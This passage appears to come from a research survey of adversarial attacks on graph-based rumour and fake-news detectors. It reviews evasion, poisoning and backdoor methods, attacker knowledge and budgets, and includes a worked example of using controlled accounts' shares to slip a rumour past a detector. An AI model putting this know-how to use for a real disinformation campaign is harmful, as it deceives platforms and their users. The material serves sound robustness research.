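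The attack is still targeted, because the attacker cares only about their own rumours. Its effect on everyone else depends on which message moves up. If a true post moves up, the attack has hidden one rumour and caused the platform to remove one true post. If another person's rumour moves up, the platform removes as many rumours as before, and overall accuracy may not change even though the attack succeeded.

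Backdoors are harder to classify as global or targeted, because the attacker need not have any particular post in mind when poisoning the training data. It makes more sense to call them targeted, with S defined as all posts that carry the trigger, since they are meant to leave all other verdicts unchanged. The attacker chooses the targets later, by inserting the trigger. The attacker also picks the label that the trigger produces, either "non-rumour" to hide rumours or "rumour" to frame true posts.

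### Which combinations have been tried on rumour detectors

The related-work passage of *SINCon* lists evasion, poisoning, global and targeted attacks as types of attack on rumour detection models and cites one paper for each. Only the evasion example, Luo, Li and colleagues, in *Message Injection Attack on Rumor Detection under the Black-Box Evasion Setting*, actually attacks rumour detectors. The other three citations are to general graph methods:

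- For poisoning, it cites *PAGCL* (2023). The abstract describes an attack on graph contrastive learning, a way of training graph models without labels, and does not mention rumours.
- For global attacks, it cites GANI, which Fang and colleagues tested on four citation networks.
- For targeted attacks, it cites the work on minimum topology attacks, which Zhang and colleagues tested on three citation networks and Polblogs.

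The list also mixes the distinction between poisoning and evasion with the one between untargeted and targeted attacks. GANI could equally have been the example of poisoning, and MiBTack an example of evasion. Lyu and colleagues had kept the two distinctions separate in 2022.

Attacks on rumour detectors fill only half of the resulting grid:

| Combination | Attacks on general GNNs | Attacks on rumour detectors |
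|---|---|---|
| Targeted evasion | RL-S2V, Nettack, MiBTack | Lyu and colleagues; Wang and colleagues; Luo and colleagues |
| Targeted poisoning | AFGSM, Nettack | The backdoor of Jin and colleagues |
| Global evasion | TDGIA | None known |
| Global poisoning | NIPA, Metattack, GANI | None known |

Most of this work is on targeted evasion. In 2023 Wang and colleagues wrote that nobody had attacked fake news detectors based on GNNs, although Lyu and colleagues had attacked a GNN rumour detector in 2022. The entry for targeted poisoning is correct only if backdoor attacks count as targeted.

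Researchers do not appear to have tested a global attack, whether by evasion or poisoning, on a graph-based rumour detector. One likely reason is that people who spread rumours mainly need their own posts to pass. A global attack would suit someone who wants the platform to lose confidence in its detector, for example by swamping its moderators with false alarms. Such an attacker would more naturally use poisoning, at least against detectors that give each post its own tree, because a global evasion attack would have to alter the trees one at a time.

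The results for Metattack and GANI are a poor guide to how much damage such poisoning would do, because both attacks altered a single graph that already contained the test nodes during training. Erdogan and colleagues found poisoning far more damaging to a GCN in that setting.

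## What the attacker is assumed to know and control

Researchers who attack a detector usually run it on their own computers, so they must decide how much of it the imagined attacker may see and what the attacker may change. They tend to describe the attacker's knowledge with one of three terms. The attacker knows all of the detector's internals in a white-box attack, some of them in a grey-box attack, and none in a black-box attack.

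Terms such as "black-box" are too coarse for comparing papers. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) point out in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* that one "black-box" attacker in the literature knew every feature the target model used, while another had only the raw data. They instead describe an attacker along four dimensions: the features the attacker can read, the learning algorithm the attacker knows, the training examples the attacker has, and the features the attacker can change.

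### Five things an attacker may know

For a graph-based rumour detector, knowledge divides into five parts:

- the architecture, such as GCN or BiGCN
- the parameters that training produced
- the graph construction, meaning what counts as a node or an edge and which features each node carries
- the training data and its labels
- the output for a given post, which may be a verdict, a score or a place in a ranking

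An attacker can have any of these without the others. Suciu and colleagues give the example of a commercial malware detector with a published architecture, private training data and some undisclosed features. A platform could likewise run BiGCN, a published model, on account data that outsiders cannot see. *Graph-Based Fake Account Detection* (Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan, 2025) lists two possible examples of such data, an account's IP address and the share of its friend requests that others accepted.

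Attackers also differ in how much of the model's output they can see. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018), which introduced RL-S2V, ranks four kinds of attacker. The strongest sees everything, including gradients, which show how much each edge affects the result. The second sees predictions with the model's confidence, and the third sees only the predicted labels. The weakest can query the model about some graphs but has to attack different ones.

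None of the four attacks below gives the attacker the target's parameters, but they differ on almost everything else.

| Attack | Paper's term | Architecture | Graph construction | Data and labels | Target's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Black-box | Unknown | Known | Message labels known | Scores and ranking |
| Wang and colleagues | Grey-box | Known | Known | Whole graph and labels known | Not used |
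| Zhu and colleagues | Black-box | Unknown | Unknown | Same training split as the detector | Not used |
| Jin and colleagues | Black-box, in transfer tests | Unknown | Known | Known, and partly changeable | Not used |

The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) defines a black-box attacker as one who has the graph, the node features and the model's output, but not its parameters, the labels or the predicted probabilities. The first two "black-box" attacks in the table do not meet this definition, because Lyu and colleagues let the attacker read probabilities, and Zhu and colleagues train their stand-in models on labels. However, Zhu's attacker does not have the graph, which an attacker under the review's definition would have.

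Luo and colleagues also use "black-box" in the title of their paper on a message-injection attack. According to *SINCon*, the attack stops adding messages to a tree once the detector's verdict changes, so the attacker must be able to see the verdict.

### Surrogates and transfer

An attacker who cannot inspect the detector can train a surrogate model and attack that instead:

1. The attacker collects posts, their shares and replies, and labels, for example from fact-checking sites.
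2. They choose a graph construction and an architecture, guessing where they don't know the detector's.
3. They train the surrogate on this data. They now have white-box access to a model, though not to the one they want to fool.
4. They search for changes that make the surrogate err, often by using its gradients.
5. They make those changes to the real post.

An attack transfers if the changes also fool the real detector. Transfer is plausible when both models learned similar patterns from similar data. It can fail if the models differ in any of the parts listed above, and the attacker may not find out until the post is public.

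Transfer tests on rumour detectors have mostly varied the architecture. Jin and colleagues prepared their backdoor on a plain GCN, GAT or GraphSAGE and then used it against EBGCN. It worked on 82–94% of attacked Twitter16 trees, compared with 99.6% in their main test, and on more than 99% of attacked Twitter15 trees. However, the surrogate and target models used the same dataset. Suciu and colleagues criticise transfer tests that vary only one kind of attacker knowledge. When they also limited the features and training examples available to the attacker, an existing evasion attack transferred less well than earlier work had suggested.

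Zhu and colleagues also vary the graph construction, so their test is the broadest. However, six of the eight detectors they attack use either a propagation tree or a user-post graph, the same two designs their surrogates use. Wang and colleagues describe training surrogates but don't mention a separate target, so their success rates may not measure transfer.

### Learning from queries

The alternative is to try changes on the detector itself and learn from its answers. RL-S2V does this with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to prefer those that earn rewards:

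1. The program picks one node, then a second, and adds or removes the edge between them. Choosing the nodes one after the other keeps the search manageable. With 1,000 nodes it has to score about 2,000 options instead of a million pairs.
2. It repeats this until it has used up its budget of edges.
3. It queries the detector and receives a reward of 1 if the verdict is now wrong and −1 if it is still right. If the detector also reveals its confidence, the program can use the size of the error as the reward, which is more informative.
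4. It starts again from the original graph, many times over, and learns which choices tend to pay off. It can then attack new graphs without further queries.

Lyu and colleagues reward their program after every added edge, which requires a new ranking from the detector each time. They run 1,000 attempts with up to 80 edges in each, so the program may need 80,000 rankings. In a simulation, these take only computing time. On a live platform, each edge would be a public action, and the attacker could not restore the original graph between attempts. The platform could also remove the post after a failed query, which would end the attack. Attacks that need this many queries are realistic only against a copy of the detector or a surrogate.

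*GRAPHTEXTACK* (2025), an attack on GNNs enhanced with language models, queries its target directly and reports better results with less computation than surrogate-based methods. But computation isn't the only constraint on an attacker who queries a platform. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion limit the number of queries to simulate content moderation more realistically, but they attack text classifiers, not graph-based ones.

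### The accounts

Wang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of controlled account: bots, which are cheap but have little history; "cyborg" accounts, which are registered by people and partly run by software; and paid crowd workers, who are expensive but have credible records. To simulate these accounts, they select existing users from the dataset by how much they have shared. For crowd workers, they take users with more than 20 shares, all of real news. Lyu and colleagues give the attacker a random 20% of the authors in the training set. A real campaign would be unlikely to obtain such a sample, because it includes ordinary people.

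These simulations also leave out the work of keeping fake accounts from being removed. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan describe three points at which a platform can catch a fake account: at registration, for example because several accounts share an IP address; soon afterwards, when other users reject most of its friend requests; or after it has been active for a long time. According to figures they cite, Facebook removed 1.3 billion fake accounts in 2021 and Twitter removed 20 million.

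Some researchers argue that fake accounts have little control over their position in a social graph, because the other person has to accept a friend request. This protection is weaker in the graphs that rumour detectors use. Sharing or replying to a public post usually needs nobody's consent, so an attacker can create these edges at will.

### Why attackers can add but not delete

General graph attacks such as RL-S2V and Nettack can add or remove edges, often anywhere in the graph. An attacker with a few accounts on a platform has far less freedom.

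Jin and colleagues note that attackers cannot tamper with other users' records. Attackers can share a post from their own accounts, but they cannot make another user share it or undo another user's share.

Deleting their own shares may not help attackers if the platform keeps a record of deleted shares, so Wang and colleagues allow only additions.

Propagation trees also limit which edges an attacker can change, because every reply has exactly one parent. Adding an edge between two existing replies would give one of them a second parent, and removing an edge would cut off a reply and everything below it from the source post. Neither result is a tree that the platform could have recorded. The only change that always produces a valid tree is attaching a new reply or repost to one existing message.

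An account cannot directly edit the edges of the news engagement graph. If an account that counts as an active user has shared ten articles, sharing an eleventh strengthens ten edges at once, so an attack that selects a single best edge has no matching action on the platform. Zhu and colleagues therefore change G, the record of who shared what, and let each detector build its own graph r(G) from the result, so that the attack at least consists of things an account can do.

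The add-only rule does not hold on a platform that lets authors delete replies to their own posts. Rumour producers could remove opposing posts there, as EBGCN's design assumes. The rule may also restrict attackers less than it seems to, since Metattack could add or delete edges and mostly added them.

### Direct and indirect action

In a direct attack, a controlled account shares or replies to the target post. In an indirect attack, an account that has already shared the target shares other posts, typically reliable news. This can work on a user-post graph, where those posts are only two edges from the target.

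Wang and colleagues considered indirect action less conspicuous but expected direct action to be more effective. They compared the two on fake stories with fewer than ten shares, using accounts for which less than 20% of the stories they shared were fake. Against a GAT, the success rate was 82% higher with direct action than with indirect action on Politifact, and 148% higher on Gossipcop. Direct action did worse than indirect action against a GCN and GraphSAGE on both datasets. An attacker who doesn't know the architecture therefore can't be sure which to choose.

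Shares of other posts add no edges to the target's propagation tree, but they can still affect the result if the detector represents each account by its past posts, as UPFD does. Wang and colleagues treat these representations as fixed during the attack because each account makes few new shares. This assumption is reasonable for small budgets, since five new posts would replace only 2.5% of UPFD's 200-tweet history.

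### Access to training data and labels

A poisoning attacker must be able to influence the training data but may not control the labels, as in clean-label poisoning. Suciu and colleagues give the example of a malware author who may get a file into a training set but cannot control whether the engineers label it malicious.

Jin and colleagues also give their attacker control over labels. The attacker can add replies to 5% of the training trees outside the target class and change those trees' labels, but can't alter existing replies. It is hard to think of anyone with exactly these powers, because an ordinary user can't change labels and a dataset's publisher could also rewrite the replies.

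### Budgets and what a moderator would notice

Every attack has a budget, which papers usually justify as a way to keep the attack inconspicuous. Dai and colleagues allow a small number of edge changes within a few steps of the target. They reason that adding many friends in a short period, or befriending someone with no friends in common, would look suspicious. Their formula limits the number and distance of the changes but not their timing, so five changes in a minute count the same as five in a year.

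They also offer an alternative to a budget: accept any change that leaves the correct label the same. For rumours this would rule out almost nothing, because a false claim stays false however many accounts share it. A budget on a rumour attack is therefore best read as a limit on cost and visibility, and the published limits are not always small:

- Zhu and colleagues allow as many new posts as the story originally had sharers, which doubles the participation. On Politifact, that averages about 130 extra accounts per story.
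- Jin and colleagues set the size of the trigger at 10% of a tree's nodes in training and 20% at deployment. Twitter15 trees range from 55 to 1,768 nodes, so the deployed trigger can be anything from 11 replies to more than 350.

Other constraints apply to the content of the added posts. Jin and colleagues require each trigger reply to resemble the message it answers, measured by the cosine similarity of their feature vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. This could help the attack survive a defence that removes unusual edges. But their method generates only feature vectors, not text a moderator could read, and they leave coherent text to future work. Zhu and colleagues copy the text of existing posts, which makes the messages readable but creates duplicates. In *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) survey a range of such attacks,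 including one that inserts real users' comments, and name evaluation under explicit budgets as an open challenge.

The attack in *SINCon* avoids similarity to the source post rather than using it as camouflage, as the other paper does. If a generated message is too similar to the post, the attacker has a language model rewrite it, because the attack works by disturbing the tree's homophily.

*SINCon* instead relies on a message limit and the one-parent rule to keep the attack inconspicuous. The one-parent rule does little to hide the attack, since every genuine reply obeys it too. The attacker also attaches each message to the most influential one in the tree, and a message's influence rises with the number of replies it has. The added messages would therefore tend to collect in one place, where a moderator could easily spot them.

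Suciu and colleagues distinguish two requirements for poisoned examples. Each example should resemble ordinary training data, and together the examples should barely reduce the model's overall accuracy. Neither requirement covers coordination, such as a group of accounts that keep acting on the same posts. Moderators and fake-account detectors can look for such coordination, but Wang, Zhu and their colleagues included neither moderators nor these detectors in their experiments.

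### One attacker, assumption by assumption

Suppose an attacker, Ilse, wants to get a rumour past the toy detector, which flags scores above 0.6. The rumour has a suspicion of 0.8 and was shared by three accounts, each with a suspicion of 0.9, so it scores 0.85. One of these accounts is Ilse's and the other two belong to strangers. She also controls four accounts with good records, each with a suspicion of 0.1. To allow for indirect action, let an account's suspicion be the mean suspicion of the other posts it has shared. Ilse's account that shared the rumour has shared three other posts, each with a suspicion of 0.9.

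Ilse cannot remove the strangers' shares, and deleting her own may not remove it from the platform's records. If her four good accounts share the rumour, the mean suspicion of its seven sharers is about 0.44 and the score is 0.62, so the detector still flags it. Indirect action alone fails by more, because the two strangers would keep the score above 0.71 even if her first account shared hundreds of harmless posts at 0.1.

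The two methods work together. If her first account shares two harmless posts, its suspicion falls to 0.58. Adding the four direct shares lowers the rumour's score to just under 0.6, so the rumour passes. The attack takes five accounts and six new shares.

To plan this, Ilse needs the scoring formula, the threshold and every sharer's suspicion, which is white-box knowledge. She could instead train a surrogate that gets everything right except the threshold, which it puts at 0.65. Under the surrogate, three good accounts are enough because they bring the score down to exactly 0.65. But the real threshold is lower, so the detector flags the rumour. If she sees only the verdict, she learns that she fell short but not by how much. If the platform then removes the rumour, her fourth account can't help. And if the detector builds its graph from replies and ignores shares, her shares have no effect.

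The attacker may also want to influence the next version of the detector. Their posts and shares could enter its training data, but moderators would assign the labels, so the attacker is limited to clean-label poisoning.

The attack is small by the usual measures, since it adds six edges, deletes none and does not damage the graph's structure. But a moderator might notice that four accounts with no history of spreading rumours all shared the same one within an hour, and a fake-account detector might find that they log in from the same IP address.

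## Evasion by adding shares and links from controlled accounts

When a controlled account shares a post, the share adds an edge to any graph that connects accounts to posts. Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2020), in *Rumor Detection on Social Media with Graph Structured Adversarial Learning*, simulated such edges to train a better detector. Three later papers describe targeted evasion attacks, which are meant to mislead detectors that are already trained. The attacks all use reinforcement learning to choose which edges to add.

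### Camouflage as a game between attacker and detector

GNN detectors tend to rate a post as more credible when it has links to credible accounts, but Yang and colleagues point out that rumour producers can buy or steal such accounts. In 2013, hijackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report an explosion at the White House, and the stock market briefly plunged.

Their graph contains accounts, posts and comments, and it also has links between accounts that follow each other. The simulated attacker may make four kinds of change:

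- link an account that has spread a rumour to accounts that haven't, as when someone buys followers
- link such an account to a non-rumour, as if it had shared ordinary news
- remove the link between a rumour and a comment that opposes it
- link an account with a clean record to a rumour, as when someone hacks or buys the account to forward it

The changed graph is

$$A' = A + C \circ S \circ M$$

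A is a table with a 1 for every pair of nodes joined by an edge and a 0 for every other pair. C has +1 where an edge is missing and −1 where one exists, so adding C to A would flip every entry. M is 1 only for pairs of nodes that the four rules cover. S contains the attacker's choices as numbers between 0 and 1, and ∘ multiplies the tables entry by entry. If S is 0.3 for a permitted missing edge, the attacker adds 30% of that edge.

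The attacker's choices for any one node sum to 1, so the total change to each node equals one edge, possibly spread over thousands of partners. A real account can't share 30% of a post, but fractional edges are useful in training because the attacker can adjust them gradually using gradients.

Training is a game between two sets of parameters:

$$\min_{\theta_d}\ \max_{\theta_s}\ \big[L_1(\theta_d) + \beta L_2(\theta_s, \theta_d)\big]$$

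L₁ is the detector's loss on the original graph, L₂ is its loss on the camouflaged graph, and β sets the weight of L₂. In each round, the attacker first adjusts θ_s, which determines S, to increase the loss. The detector then adjusts its parameters, θ_d, to reduce it. The attacker has white-box access and knows the labels. The loss covers all training posts, so the attack is global in form. However, Yang and colleagues used it only to train the detector and did not measure how much damage it could do.

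The resulting detector, CGAT, correctly labelled 94.0% of test posts from Weibo and 89.2% from Twitter. Without the camouflaged graph, the same design reached 91.0% and 86.9%. The Twitter data are the 5,802 posts in the original version of PHEME, and the Weibo data come from a collection of 3,387 posts, which is smaller than the usual one.

The four rules seem to account for most of the gain. When Yang and colleagues let the attacker change edges between any two nodes, accuracy was 91.3% and 87.1%, close to the accuracy with no attacker. An existing general-purpose graph attack gave similar results (91.2% and 87.2%).

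These figures show that camouflage training helped the detector classify about 20 more ordinary posts correctly in the Weibo test set and 27 more in the Twitter one. None of the posts had been attacked, so the figures are not evidence that CGAT resists attacks.

### AdRumor-RL: pushing rumours down a ranking

Three members of the same team later built an attack called AdRumor-RL. Lyu and colleagues first released the paper in 2022 and published a revised version in 2023. The attacker sees the detector's output but not its internals, and can add edges only between accounts and messages they control. These belong to 20% of the authors in the training set. The attacker aims to make their own rumours look less suspicious, especially the influential ones.

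The detector ranks all messages by suspicion, with the most suspicious in position 1. The attacker tries to lower this score:

$$J = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{w_i}{\log\big(f(v_i)+1\big)}$$

Here n is the number of target rumours, f(v_i) is the position of rumour i in the ranking, and w_i is its influence, which depends on who posted or shared it and on how many reposts and comments it has. Z scales the total to between 0 and 1, and Lyu and colleagues report the result multiplied by 100.

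The logarithm makes the top of the ranking count most. With logarithms to base 2, a rumour contributes its full weight in position 1, half in position 3 and a third in position 7. Falling from position 1,023 to 2,047 lowers its contribution by less than 1% of its full weight. But a platform that removes the top 100 messages would still remove a rumour that fell from position 1 to position 3. A lower J means that influential rumours rank lower, but it doesn't measure how many of them escaped removal.

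#### How the attack chooses edges

The graph consists of many separate parts with no edges between them, 2,392 in the Weibo data. AdRumor-RL uses this to divide each choice into two smaller ones:

1. It picks two parts of the graph, one that contains a target rumour and one that contains a controlled account or message. They may be the same part.
2. It picks one node from each, so that the pair consists of a controlled account and a controlled message with no edge between them.

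After adding the edge, it carries on as RL-S2V does, repeating these steps until the budget runs out and learning over many attempts.

The program compares the options by describing each with a list of features, x, and predicting its payoff as a weighted sum of those features, xᵀθ. The features include the size of each part, the influence of its accounts and messages, how suspicious its rumours look, and how many edges the attack has already added there. While learning, the program also gives a bonus to options unlike those it has tried, so that it doesn't settle too early on a mediocre strategy.

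A weighted sum is simpler than the neural networks that such programs normally use, and people can read its weights. In one successful run on Weibo, the weights favoured connections to parts of the graph with less suspicious messages and discouraged adding more edges around nodes that the attack had already used. The simple policy was also more effective, as the attack became much weaker when Lyu and colleagues replaced their hand-made features with ones learned by a GNN.

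#### Credit for each edge

It is hard to tell from only the total result of 60 edges which of them helped. AdRumor-RL therefore credits each edge with the change it caused, J(t−1) − J(t), where t is the edge's place in the sequence. These changes add up to the total, so no part of the result is counted twice.

Early edges usually achieve more than late ones, so the program subtracts from each edge's credit the average credit for the same step in other attempts. If the first edge typically lowers J by 2 points and the fiftieth by 0.1, a reduction of 0.3 is good for a fiftieth edge but poor for a first. This method helped most in long attacks. In short ones, crediting every edge with the total result sometimes worked as well or better.

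#### Results

The largest effect was on the Twitter data in the 2022 version. With 60 edges, AdRumor-RL lowered J by 27.30 points from 63.49, a fall of 43%. The best simple rule, which picked the most influential target rumour each time, lowered J by 19.35 points, or 30%, and random edges lowered it by 2.32 points. With a budget of only 30 edges, AdRumor-RL still lowered J by 25.17 points.

The 2023 version omits Twitter but tests six detectors on Weibo and PHEME. One is CGAT, although Lyu and colleagues attacked only its graph-processing part. Two are versions of R-GCN, a GCN that learns separate weights for each type of edge. The table gives the starting value of J and how many points each attack lowered it by, with 80 edges on Weibo and 60 on PHEME.

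| Detector | Weibo: start | AdRumor-RL | Best simple rule | PHEME: start | AdRumor-RL | Best simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 62.43 | 8.95 | 2.13 | 40.71 | 2.45 | 0.64 |
| GAT | 63.23 | 10.13 | 5.87 | 39.46 | 1.34 | 0.45 |
| GraphSAGE | 64.25 | 9.49 | 7.58 | 44.54 | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| R-GCN | 56.03 | 4.83 | 2.11 | 40.01 | 4.52 | 2.72 |
| CGAT | 64.96 | 11.68 | 2.05 | 38.67 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
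| R-GCN without text | 58.70 | 5.48 | 4.04 | 45.14 | 10.79 | 7.38 |

CGAT had the largest fall of the six on Weibo and the smallest on PHEME, so camouflage training did not protect it consistently. It performed well against the simple rules, which add the kinds of edges it had seen in training.

The starting values and AdRumor-RL's falls in the last row are identical to those in the 2022 version, which suggests that the detector in that version did not use text. The 43% fall on Twitter is therefore probably for a detector that used only the graph. On PHEME, adding text to R-GCN more than halved the effect of the attack.

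Lyu and colleagues attacked messages from the detectors' own training set, on the grounds that reinforcement learning learns from experience. The detectors were unusually accurate on those messages. GraphSAGE, for example, classified 100% of the Weibo training messages correctly but only 70.7% of the test messages. On the PHEME test set, the six detectors scored between 66.8% and 71.2%, while labelling everything "non-rumour" would score about 66%. How well the attack would hide new rumours is therefore hard to judge, because the detectors could barely identify them even without an attack.

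### Bots, cyborgs and crowd workers together

Wang and colleagues wanted to simulate a campaign in which several kinds of account work together. Their grey-box attacker lacks only the detector's parameters, and tries to change the verdicts on 62 stories from Politifact and 1,547 from Gossipcop.

The attacker controls more bots than cyborgs or crowd workers, but each bot can add fewer shares:

| Group | Existing accounts that stand in for it | Politifact | Gossipcop | New shares per account |
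|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | One earlier share | 100 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Cyborgs | More than 10 earlier shares | 50 | 500 | 3 |
| Crowd workers | More than 20, all of real news | 20 | 100 | 5 |

If every account uses its full allowance, the attack adds 350 shares on Politifact and 3,000 on Gossipcop.

Each group has its own learning program, or agent. The agent uses a two-layer GraphSAGE to represent every account and post as a vector, and estimates the value of a share from the vectors of the account and the post. A central controller combines the three agents' choices in fixed proportions and adds the shares to the graph. The agents all receive the same reward, which, as in RL-S2V, depends on whether the surrogate detector misclassifies each target. An agent can therefore be rewarded for an action that only works in combination with another group's.

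The main experiments use indirect action. The success rate is the share of target stories that the detector misclassifies after the attack. For fake stories, Wang and colleagues compare it with the rate when the same kinds of account share posts at random:

| Dataset and detector | Random shares | Multi-agent attack | Gain in percentage points | Gain relative to random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politifact, GCN | 45% | 92% | 47 | 104% |
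| Politifact, GAT | 14% | 33% | 19 | 136% |
| Politifact, GraphSAGE | 13% | 28% | 15 | 115% |
| Gossipcop, GCN | 28% | 64% | 36 | 129% |
| Gossipcop, GAT | 6% | 21% | 15 | 250% |
| Gossipcop, GraphSAGE | 25% | 36% | 11 | 44% |

The last column differs from the published gains for Politifact, which are 51%, 58% and 54%, because Wang and colleagues divided those gains by the new success rate but divided the Gossipcop gains by the old one. This made the attack on the GCN and GAT look much more effective on Gossipcop than on Politifact. When both sets of gains are calculated the same way, which dataset has the larger relative gain depends on the detector. In percentage points, the gain is larger on Politifact for all three detectors.

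The learned attack did not always outperform random ones. For real stories on Politifact, it made the GCN misclassify 31% of targets, compared with 33% for random shares and 38% for randomly connected new accounts.

The lower success rates may also include errors that the attack did not cause. Before the attack, the three detectors misclassified 12–20% of stories. A success rate of 14% could therefore mean that the attack had no effect, unless the detector had classified all the target stories correctly beforehand. Wang and colleagues don't report the error rate on the target stories before the attack.

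The attack also succeeded more often on stories near the decision boundary. Against GAT on Politifact, it succeeded on 33% of fake stories scored between 0.5 and 0.7, but on only 18% of the others. GAT's overall result is also 33%, so the main results may cover only stories that started near the boundary.

#### Why the GCN was so easy to mislead

The GCN was by far the weakest of the three detectors. Even randomly connected new accounts, with 210 added edges, made it misclassify 48% of Politifact's fake stories, compared with 12% for GAT and 14% for GraphSAGE. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the GCN's use of a weighted mean to combine neighbours, citing earlier work that found such a mean breaks down easily under attack.

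Indirect action requires an account that has already shared the target. The crowd workers have shared only real news, so none of them can have shared a fake target, and Wang and colleagues don't explain how these accounts could affect one. Yet on Politifact, the crowd workers alone made the GCN misclassify 86% of fake stories. They made GAT misclassify 8% and GraphSAGE 13%, which is no better than random shares.

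One possible explanation is that a GCN weights each neighbour by its number of links. When a crowd worker shares a real story two edges from the target, that story gains a link and its influence on the target changes. GAT and GraphSAGE don't use link counts this way. If this is right, part of the 92% comes from the GCN's weighting and has little to do with the accounts' good reputation.

### SI2AF: attacking through a story's community

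Zeng, Peng and Li objected that earlier attacks treat each target in isolation from the posts around it. Their 2025 paper, *Robustness Evaluation of Graph-based News Detection Using Network Structural Information*, presents SI2AF, which first looks for the community of accounts and posts that a target belongs to.

The attacker has the same numbers of bots, cyborgs and crowd workers as in the multi-agent attack, and again tries to change the verdicts on chosen stories. It doesn't know the detector's parameters, but it sees the whole user-post graph, knows which stories are fake and can read the detector's verdicts. The formal budget limits the number of accounts but not the number of shares.

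#### Finding communities with structural entropy

Structural entropy measures the average number of bits needed to describe each step of a random walk through the user-post graph. The walk goes from an account to a post it has shared, then to another account that shared the post, and so on. If the graph contains close-knit communities, most steps stay inside one, so the description is shorter if it names the community only when it changes.

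For a community α inside a larger community α⁻, the entropy is

$$H^{T}(G;\alpha) = -\frac{g_\alpha}{\mathcal{V}_\lambda}\,\log_2\frac{\mathcal{V}_\alpha}{\mathcal{V}_{\alpha^-}}$$

T is a division of the graph G into communities and sub-communities. 𝒱 is a community's volume, the total number of edges its members have, and λ stands for the whole graph. g_α is the number of edges that leave the community. In practice, Zeng and colleagues give an edge more weight if the post resembles the account's earlier posts.

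Suppose the whole graph has a volume of 20 and a community has half of it. The logarithm is then −1, and the community's entropy is g_α/20, which is 0.1 bits if two edges leave the community and 0.4 bits if eight do. SI2AF looks for the division with the lowest total entropy, which tends to group accounts with the posts they often share.

#### Three ways to use the community

SI2AF also uses entropy to estimate each account's influence. It ranks all accounts by this estimate and draws bots, cyborgs and crowd workers from the low, middle and high tiers. Zeng and colleagues prefer this to counting shares because most accounts have shared only one story and would tie. But the estimate does not account for whether those stories were true, so their "crowd workers" are chosen only for influence, whereas those of Wang and colleagues had shared only true stories.

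At each step, three agents suggest new shares and a controller selects one, with a preference for accounts that belong to the same communities as the target. The share can take three forms:

- In a direct attack, the account shares the target itself.
- In an indirect attack, it shares a real story from the target's community.
- In a feedback attack, it shares another fake story from the community.

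The feedback attack, SI2AF, trains its agents using the detector's verdicts. Most single shares don't change the verdict on the target, so an agent rewarded only for changing it learns very slowly. SI2AF therefore gives a reward of 1 if the detector misclassifies the target, and otherwise a partial reward equal to the fraction of the community's other fake stories that the detector misclassifies. The partial reward indicates whether the agents are making the detector less accurate in that part of the graph.

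On fake stories from Gossipcop, direct shares did most of the work against most detectors:

| Detector | Direct only | Direct and indirect | Direct and feedback | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 85% | 86% | 86% | 90% |
| GCN | 74% | 80% | 84% | 87% |
| GraphSAGE | 10% | 11% | 19% | 21% |
| BiGCN | 28% | 34% | 31% | 60% |
| GCAN | 74% | 81% | 77% | 88% |

GCAN, another graph-based detector, uses attention to relate a story to the accounts that share it. BiGCN stands out because adding either shares or links alone helped the attack only slightly, while adding both doubled its success rate.

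The attack also loses focus if the community is too large, because it then includes stories that have little to do with the target. Adding more accounts raised the success rate at first, but the rate then levelled off.

#### A 17% gain, or seven percentage points

Zeng and colleagues compared SI2AF with five other attacks in 20 settings, covering every combination of five detectors, two datasets, and fake or real stories. SI2AF had the highest success rate in every setting. They report an average relative improvement of 16.71% over the next-best attack in each setting. The 20 individual improvements in their results average slightly more, at 17.2%, or seven percentage points in absolute terms.

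SI2AF's gains over the next-best attack range from one to 22 percentage points. On fake Gossipcop stories, SI2AF misled GraphSAGE 21% of the time and the next-best attack 20%, a difference well within the variation between runs. The largest gain was on real Politifact stories, where success against GAT rose from 47% to 69%.

The comparison includes a new run of the multi-agent attack, with the published code and the same numbers of accounts. For fake stories, the success rates are often very different from the original ones:

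| Detector | Politifact: Wang and colleagues | Politifact: Zeng and colleagues | Gossipcop: Wang and colleagues | Gossipcop: Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 92% | 21% | 64% | 78% |
| GAT | 33% | 30% | 21% | 80% |
| GraphSAGE | 28% | 35% | 36% | 13% |

The type of action may explain part of this. The original figures are for indirect action, while in the one case Zeng and colleagues illustrate, the multi-agent attack shares the target directly. Wang and colleagues found direct action more effective than indirect action against GAT, but less effective against the GCN and GraphSAGE. That pattern fits the three largest changes in the table but not the GCN's higher rate on Gossipcop.

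The detectors also differed, despite having the same architectures. Before any attack, the GCN's accuracy on Gossipcop was 83% in the first paper and 94% in the second. Whatever the cause, these differences are far larger than SI2AF's average lead of seven points. A success rate from one paper is therefore a poor guide to how well the same attack will work against another team's version of the same detector.

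### Widely shared stories are harder to hide

In the toy detector, a widely shared story takes more accounts to hide. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in real detectors. They grouped fake stories by degree, the number of accounts that had shared each one, and attacked each group indirectly with 10 crowd workers on Politifact and 50 on Gossipcop.

| Dataset and detector | Fewer than 10 sharers | 10 to 99 | 100 or more |
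|---|---|---|---|
| Politifact, GCN | 30% | 15% | 6% |
| Politifact, GAT | 16% | 14% | 3% |
| Politifact, GraphSAGE | 21% | 11% | 3% |
| Gossipcop, GCN | 22% | 13% | 2% |
| Gossipcop, GAT | 14% | 11% | 2% |
| Gossipcop, GraphSAGE | 25% | 12% | 5% |

For the GCN, success fell by 80% on Politifact and 91% on Gossipcop between the first group and the last. For GAT, success fell only slightly between the first and second groups, and Wang and colleagues suggest that GAT's learned weights make it less sensitive to the number of neighbours. The Politifact figures are weak evidence for this because the groups shared only 62 targets, so a gap of two points is about one story at most.

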